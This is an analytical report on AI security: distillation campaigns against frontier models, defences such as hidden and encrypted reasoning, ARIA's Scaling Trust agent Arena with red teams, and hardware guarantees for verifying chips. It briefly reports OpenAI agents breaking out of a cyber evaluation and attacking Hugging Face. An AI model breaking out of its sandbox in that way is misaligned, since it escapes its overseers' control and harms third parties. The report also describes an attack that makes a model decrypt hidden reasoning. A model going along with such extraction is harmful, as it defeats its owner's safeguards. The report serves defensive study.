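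Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts asked for coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can guide the training of a student model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

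Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Google reported that a single campaign had sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a letter of 12 February in which OpenAI warned a congressional committee about Chinese companies.

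These figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies, but its post contains no logs that outsiders could check. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back the same competitors. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. Computer Weekly notes that the American laboratories have also been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

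In September the US government backed the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name six Chinese firms and claim that distillation is the core of their AI development. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

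The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the students gained. Measuring that would require training the same student with and without the copied answers. OpenAI has run a similar experiment on its own models to see how much more cyber skill a student gains from the teacher's exact reasoning than from what users normally see. OpenAI and Anthropic are both concerned that a student can acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards, a concern that doesn't depend on who owns the answers.

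### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Limits on each account do little against a large network of accounts. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, or around seven a day over three months. Bandwidth limits of the kind that protect model weights do no better. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes of text, all of it sent as ordinary output.

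| Measure | Main way around it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each account | Many accounts | Heavy users run out of queries |
| Identity checks | Resellers and false identities | Delay and less privacy |
| Hiding scores | Training on the text alone | No measure of the model's confidence |
| Hiding reasoning | Tricking the model into repeating it | Answers are harder to check |
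| Altering answers to suspects | Testing their quality before use | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected |
| Watermarks | Rewording the text | Possibly slightly worse writing |

A watermark makes a model slightly favour words from a secret list. If the list covers half the vocabulary, a 200-word text without the watermark will contain about 100 listed words, and a count of 130 would be very unlikely by chance. Another model trained on enough watermarked text may learn the same bias, which would give the original model's owner evidence of copying, but only after it has happened.

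The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. They also report that Chinese companies use quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a skilled distiller may notice the changes. But an honest customer who looks suspicious, such as a company testing thousands of similar prompts, may receive a bad answer and rely on it.

Laboratories have recently focused on hiding the model's reasoning, which is especially valuable training data. Anthropic's service returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that an attacker could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt a block and print its contents. On newer models, the service now checks that everything before the block is unchanged. At first this check applied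 only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone.

Honest developers also edit earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation or change an agent's tools. They now have to alter their software or let the service drop the reasoning, and dropping it can make Claude use many more tokens.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims early evidence that its new methods cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts its false positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when they produce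 no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but honest customers can also pay for requests that the filter blocks by mistake.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. This makes it more likely that the campaigns are real, since a company has little reason to refuse paying customers. It doesn't confirm the reduction of 90 to 99%, because Anthropic can't count data taken by distillers it didn't notice. Clubic adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

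OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a more controlled comparison. In an internal test, automated attackers that adapted to the defences recovered hidden reasoning in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards. If those rates held for 16 million attempts, an attacker would recover about 8.6 million pieces of reasoning from the older model and about 32,000 from the newer one. Independent testers have not yet confirmed the result.

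None of these measures stops someone from buying conversation logs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs from legitimate accounts. Account checks and filters would not flag the original users, because they asked ordinary questions for their own purposes.

### The UK's eighth research area

The UK government calls its eighth area "Adversarial machine learning defence", but the description is narrower than the title. It covers answers that reveal information about the model or its data, or that "enable indirect extraction attempts". This includes what GARD's software library calls extraction and inference, but not evasion or poisoning. The subjects of GARD and TrojAI fall mostly outside the area, even though the same call lists attempts to change a system's behaviour among its main threats. Officials could widen the area or deal with those attacks elsewhere in the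 programme.

The Confidential Computing Consortium told the government that model extraction through an API cannot be fully prevented, so a useful project would measure how much each defence slows distillation and how many honest users it affects. With a laboratory's consent, independent researchers could open ordinary accounts, collect the model's answers and train a small student model on them, first with the defence off and then with it on. The difference between the two students' test scores would show how much the defence hindered distillation, which a count of blocked requests can't.

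## Two funding calls for verification between parties who distrust each other

Most of the work described so far protects one company's model, or one customer's data, from whoever runs the machine. Two funders are addressing cases where each side has its own machines and neither wants the other to inspect them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme for AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of people with competing interests. This programme is separate from the government's call on secure AI infrastructure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held a grant round in 2024 for hardware that rival companies or states could use to check what an AI chip had been doing.

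### Why agents would need to negotiate and verify

ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme's founding thesis, starts from the time and money people spend finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Agents could do this more cheaply, but only if they can believe each other. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, the website of a research centre that ARIA funds, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent claims that the supplier's parts meet the specification, its emissions are low and its finances are sound. The records that would prove this are confidential. Human auditors can inspect them today, but are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

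ARIA divides the agent's job into four components. The right-hand column applies them to the manufacturer.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering | The user's vague wishes | A security policy | Never reveal our highest price, and accept only proven emissions figures |
| Negotiation | Each side's policy | A shared policy | The supplier will prove its emissions are below a limit but keep the exact figure secret |
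| Security reasoning | The policy | A protocol that carries it out | A suitable cryptographic proof |
| Reporting | A record of what happened | A short, convincing statement | Evidence for the manufacturer that both agents followed the protocol |

One challenge ARIA suggests shows what security reasoning involves. Two agents each hold a secret list. They score if they find the entries they have in common, and lose if either learns anything more. Suppose the first agent's list is 2 and 3, and the second's is 3 and 5. The first agent secretly chooses the power 3, and the second chooses 5. Each agent raises each of its entries to its power, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder to the other agent, which does the same to that remainder using its own power.

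| Entry | Owner | After the owner's power | After the other agent's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First agent | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | First agent | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | Second agent | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | Second agent | 20 | 19 |

The order of the two powers doesn't matter, so the shared entry becomes 12 on both lists. If 23 were replaced with a number hundreds of digits long, neither agent could work backwards to the other's unshared entries. But each would still learn the length of the other's list, which would lose the game under the rules of this challenge. The agents could fix this by adding dummy entries if they noticed the problem.

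ARIA puts today's agents at the lowest of four levels of security reasoning, where they make suggestions to a human. It wants to focus on Level 2, where an agent picks suitable protocols from approved libraries, and Level 4, where the agent invents new cryptography. Level 2 looks much more useful in the near term because cryptographers have spent years attacking the established protocols, while a newly invented one might appear to work until somebody exploited a flaw.

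ARIA leaves to others the problem of making agents capable and faithful, arguing that progress on coordination is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That is reasonable for the other party's agent, since a good protocol assumes that the other party may cheat. It is less convincing for the user's own agent, which could follow a secure protocol while pursuing the wrong goal.

ARIA's thesis treats secure hardware as practical now but weaker, and advanced cryptography as stronger but often too slow. ARIA would use hardware when the stakes are low, and cryptography when the stakes are high and the computation is small or not urgent. This fits the evidence from the cheap physical attacks of 2025, but it leaves no good tool for large, urgent computations with high stakes, such as checking a rival's frontier model before it is deployed.

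### The terms of the February 2026 call

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) opened on 10 February and closed on 24 March. It offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months.

| | Tooling | Research centres | Smaller research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams expected | 4 to 6 | 3 | 4 to 12 |
| Size of each grant | £200,000 to £2 million | About £2–3 million | About £100,000–300,000 |
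| Length | 3 to 12 months | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 18 months |

At these sizes, the first round would cost about £7 million to £25 million, at most half the budget. Much of the rest is for the Arena, a competition in which agents will test the tools against one another. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), the tender for building and running the Arena, sets aside £10 million over three years. The initial prize pool is a further £8 million.

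Grant holders must publish their software under permissive open-source licences, though ARIA will consider exceptions. Competitors in the Arena can keep their agents secret during a season but have to publish a winning agent to collect the prize.

These conditions matter partly because of who designed the programme. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* overview page lists Alex Obadia as programme director. He co-founded Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum blockchain. Nicola Greco, the external technical adviser, led cryptography research at Protocol Labs. Both also invest in technology companies. Their experience is relevant because blockchain companies have funded much of the recent progress in zero-knowledge proofs, but it may also incline them to use cryptography for problems that a contract or an inspector could solve. Open licences make it harder for any one company to profit from a preference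 for cryptography.

### How the Arena would score agents

In each Arena challenge, several agents receive tasks and security policies, such as a rule against revealing a customer's budget. ARIA plans to give every agent two main scores, one for how well it completes its tasks (utility) and one for how well it follows its policies (security). Secondary measures would cover cost and performance across different challenges. Some teams will enter as red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies.

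ARIA proposes plotting an agent's scores for security and task completion on one graph, which lets each user decide how much risk to accept. A security score alone isn't enough, because an agent that never communicates leaks nothing but is useless. A single combined score would hide differences that matter to users. An agent that completes every task but breaks its policy 40% of the time would average 80%, the same as one that completes 62% of its tasks and keeps to its policy 98% of the time, but a hospital would want the second agent.

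Establishing a high security score will take many sessions. An agent that completes 300 sessions without a leak could still have a true leak rate of about 1%, since an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of leaking in none of them. Red teams also adapt, so a good score against this season's attackers is only moderate evidence of how the agent will do against next season's.

The tender sets aside £250,000 a quarter for prizes in individual challenges, plus a £1 million grand prize for each season. ARIA's roadmap has a season every quarter, so the £8 million would fund six seasons.

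The tender also asks bidders to plan for attacks on the Arena itself: agents that break out of their sandboxes, fake accounts that distort the rankings, and theft of competitors' strategies. It proposes an independent committee to review safety. ARIA wrote the tender in March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face.

### Trusted hardware and evidence from the physical world

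The fundamental research track has four parts. The first, formal AI security, seeks exact definitions of what an AI attacker can do, so that researchers can prove a system secure instead of just failing to break it. Another part concerns agents that write and verify their own cryptographic protocols. This part is more prominent in a later version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis*, which dropped game theory as a core subject. The track also funds open-ended ideas.

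The remaining part, which ARIA calls "Nature Crypto", is the closest to trusted computing. It covers how an agent can tell that a sensor reading is authentic, that a factory made something the way it claimed, or that nobody has tampered with a biological sample. ARIA lists three topics: authenticated readings of the physical world, physical properties that can serve as a root of trust, and trusted hardware.

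Physically unclonable functions are an example of the second topic. A chip contains many pairs of circuits with the same design, but tiny manufacturing differences make one circuit in each pair slightly faster. The chip races each pair and records the winner as a 0 or a 1. Racing 256 pairs gives a 256-bit fingerprint that the factory did not choose and would struggle to copy. Heat and ageing can change the result of a close race, so the chip needs a way to correct a few wrong bits. The Trustless TEE Initiative's planned chips would regenerate their signing keys from such variations.

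A signature from such a chip shows which sensor produced a reading, but not that the sensor was measuring the right thing. A dishonest shipper could put a genuine, tamper-resistant thermometer in a small fridge while the cargo gets warm. Sealing the sensor inside the package, or comparing its readings with those of nearby sensors, would make this harder.

The Scaling Trust call has only one line on trusted hardware. In it, ARIA asks for secure enclaves and tamper-resistant hardware adapted to physical uses, such as tamper-resistant sensors, but does not mention AI accelerators. An applicant could propose work on accelerators, but the programme is unlikely to produce the redesigned memory encryption or sealed GPUs needed to protect model weights.

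### Who has received money, and whether the Arena is running

By October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed seven tooling projects, one more than the call had expected.

| Project | Lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) | Martin Kleppmann (Cambridge) and Martin Pompéry (SINE Foundation) | Proofs of claims about organisations |
| Project HAMMER | Davide Crapis (Multiscalar Intelligence) | Tools for secure dealings between agents |
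| Agentic Security Reasoner | Tariq Elahi (Edinburgh) | Security reasoning for new protocols |
| Manufacturing Grounding | Sebastian Pattinson and Douglas Brion (Matta) | Data from autonomous manufacturing |
| Dovetail | Samuele Marro (Institute for Decentralized AI) | Automatic design of protocols |
| ProtoSage and ProtoBench | Peter Gilbert (RDI Foundation) | Auditing cryptographic protocols |
| Physical Watermarking | Amanda Prorok (Cambridge) | Watermarks in robots' movements |

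Kleppmann, Crapis and Marro had each led one of the 14 short projects in ARIA's *Scaling Trust* discovery phase, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. For his project, Marro's team studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow the equivalent of a contract, according to ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*.

The research track has started more slowly. ARIA describes two theory teams, one investigating whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself and the other working on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. It is unclear whether ARIA has chosen any of the three research centres. CCTI calls itself a research centre, and the £2.4 million grant it announced on 9 November is above the limit for tooling projects and within the range for centres. But ARIA lists CCTI under tooling and was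 still inviting bids for three centres in December.

ARIA also probably signed most of its Scaling Trust grants after June, later than planned. It had told applicants to sign their contracts by 12 June. But ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which covers contracts and grants above £25,000 signed from April to June, includes only one labelled Scaling Trust, worth £27,800 for community building. ARIA may have recorded some grants under another heading.

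New applicants can now apply at any time. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the first deadline was 31 October, decisions were due on 30 November, and ARIA may make no awards in a given quarter. ARIA forecast £10 million for this rolling call, shared with its Safeguarded AI programme. At the start of December, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* funding page had no dates for the next round.

The Arena has not launched yet. The tender set the launch for October 2026, but ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on the Arena now gives early 2027. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are helping to build it and have published an initial specification. It will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, trade with each other, operate machines and sell real products. The tender suggested starting with a purely digital version, so the current plan is more ambitious, which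 may explain some of the delay.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

ARIA's agents can walk away from a deal if the other side won't provide evidence. Two states that have agreed to limit AI training have a harder problem, because each needs to know what the other is doing on chips it never sees. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) for this purpose.

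The system adds a guarantee processor to each AI accelerator, a small, separate processor with an open design that both sides can audit. In the strongest version, it sits on the path that data take into and out of the accelerator, so it can measure and block the work. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone drills into the enclosure, sensors detect the change and the guarantee processor erases its keys, so it can no longer sign anything. The owner can always destroy the device, but should not be able to open it and pass it off as intact.

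FlexHEG resembles the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues proposed, but that module protects a model's owner from thieves, so the owner would want it to work. FlexHEG protects outsiders from the chip's owner, who may have years and the resources of a national laboratory to defeat it.

The guarantee processor enforces a set of rules that the parties can change without replacing the chip. For example, a treaty might first require only a record of how much computing each training run used, and later set a maximum. The processor accepts new rules only with valid signatures. It also has to keep a version number that can only increase, so that the owner can't reinstall an older, more lenient set.

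### Checking a chip's country without learning its address

Export controls depend on where chips are, and a guarantee processor could check this by timing messages. A regulator could use this method, for example, to check whether a chip is in the United Kingdom.

1. The regulator sends the processor a fresh random number.
2. The processor sends another random number to a trusted server in Manchester and starts its clock.
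3. The server signs the number and sends it back.
4. The processor checks the signature and stops its clock. Suppose the round trip took 1 millisecond.
5. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from Manchester. Everywhere within that distance is in the UK.
6. The processor signs the statement "in the UK" together with the regulator's number, and keeps the timings to itself.

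Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so an honest chip can fail the location check. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a round trip between London and a server in Manchester, 260 kilometres away, would take at least 2.6 milliseconds, and a chip in London would have to use a closer server. A country needs several servers to cover all its data centres, and it may be impossible to tell which country a chip close to a border is in.

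Cheating requires an attack on the processor. If its clock ran at a tenth of the proper speed, a 10-millisecond trip would look like 1 millisecond, so the clock has to be inside the enclosure. The Manchester server could do the timing instead, but it would then learn the chip's distance. Even if it doesn't do the timing, it may see a network address that reveals roughly where the chip is. A thief who extracted the signing key could have another device in Manchester pose as the chip while the real one worked abroad. TEE.fail shows that the enclosure has to be much better than the protection on today's servers.

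Simpler location checks already attract investors. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid Computing, which has 15 employees, closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November to sell hardware-attested evidence of where AI models run. A bank that has promised to keep data in the European Union is easier to serve than a state that distrusts the other party, because the bank and its cloud company usually both want the check to succeed.

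### Which mechanisms are feasible

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility. Such ratings go out of date quickly, and the taxonomy's outdated claim about confidential computing across several GPUs made some mechanisms look further from feasible than they were.

Much depends on whether a mechanism can use chips that already exist and whether it has to withstand their owner.

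| Mechanism | What it needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A signing key in the chip, and nearby servers | Theft of the key |
| Proof of which software started | Attestation, which current chips have | Physical attacks by the owner |
| Record of computing used | A trustworthy counter on every chip | Work moved to chips without counters |
| Limit on the size of a training run | Counters that can recognise one run spread over many chips | Runs disguised as several smaller jobs |
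| Safety test before a model can run | A guarantee processor that controls the accelerator's data | New hardware, and agreement on the test |

The first two could work in a limited form within months for owners who cooperate. The last two need new hardware and rules that define a single training run. Without that definition, a company could train a model in ten stages and claim that each was a separate run, and a processor couldn't settle the dispute.

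Cryptography could provide some of this verification without special chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of a model's output could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. However, a zero-knowledge proof covers only the computation someone chooses to prove, so it cannot show that a company has no secret training run elsewhere. Ruling out secret runs requires a check on every relevant chip or some other way to find data centres.

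### The objections, and how far the replies go

A guarantee processor sees everything the accelerator processes, which could include military plans or a company's unreleased model. Petrie and colleagues reply that the processor would report only whether its owner had kept the rules, and that anyone could audit the design. This reply is sound for a fixed set of questions, but an inspector who can choose new ones could combine yes-or-no answers to work out confidential details. For example, an inspector could ask whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computing, adjust the threshold after each answer, and find one value among a million in 20 questions.

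The state or company that controls the rules could also misuse them. A government able to sign updates could shut down a rival's chips during a war, and a repressive one could demand reports on its own citizens' work. The proposers want the parties to agree on the rules together. If each side held one of two keys and every update needed both, neither could change the rules alone. But either side could then block an urgent security fix. A buyer might also suspect that the chip's maker had hidden a way around the signatures, and an open design alone would not rule this out.

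Evasion is harder to address because chips already sold have no guarantee processor, and a state could make its own chips or link many weaker ones. Petrie and Aarne propose either limiting an agreement to certain high-risk data centres or covering all chips above a performance threshold. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips doubled every year and all new chips had the processor, older chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. That would still be a great deal of computing power, and this growth would not protect against a secret chip factory.

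The strongest design would also be expensive. It needs changes to the accelerator, a sealed case that still lets heat out, and a chip maker willing to do the work before any law requires it. Engineers could not easily repair a GPU inside a case that destroys its keys when opened. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with firmware on existing chips and moving to custom hardware later. The early version would be cheap, but it would rely on chips whose security researchers broke in 2025. It might be good enough to catch smugglers who resell a few hundred GPUs, but much too weak to verify a treaty between great powers.

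### How soon each effort would learn that it had failed

ARIA has set success criteria for its tools that it can measure every quarter. The tools should rank well in the Arena, raise an agent's utility and security scores, improve faster than the average competitor, and gain users outside the programme. Under the roadmap, the first full cycle of the Arena is also a test of the programme itself, after which ARIA will decide whether to continue or change its methods.

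The delay has weakened that test. ARIA plans to review its teams in mid-2027 and give more money to the best ones. An October 2026 launch would have given it about nine months of results by then, but an early 2027 launch may give it only three to six. Most tooling grants last no more than a year, so some teams could finish before the Arena has produced much evidence about their work.

For fundamental research, ARIA agrees milestones with each team rather than setting common targets. It counts a proof that something is impossible as a success. This is sensible because such a proof could save other teams years of effort, but it also means that a project can do well by ARIA's standards without making any agent safer to use.

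Hardware guarantees have a simpler technical test. Funders could pay an independent laboratory to try to extract the key from a sealed prototype without triggering the sensors. A successful attack would show within weeks that the prototype is not secure, before anyone had changed a production chip. A failed attack would be less conclusive, because a state could spend far more on the attempt. It might take a decade to find out whether rival governments would accept the device and whether enough chips would carry it. Funders should therefore pay for the attack on the prototype first, because less money would be lost if the design failed at that stage.
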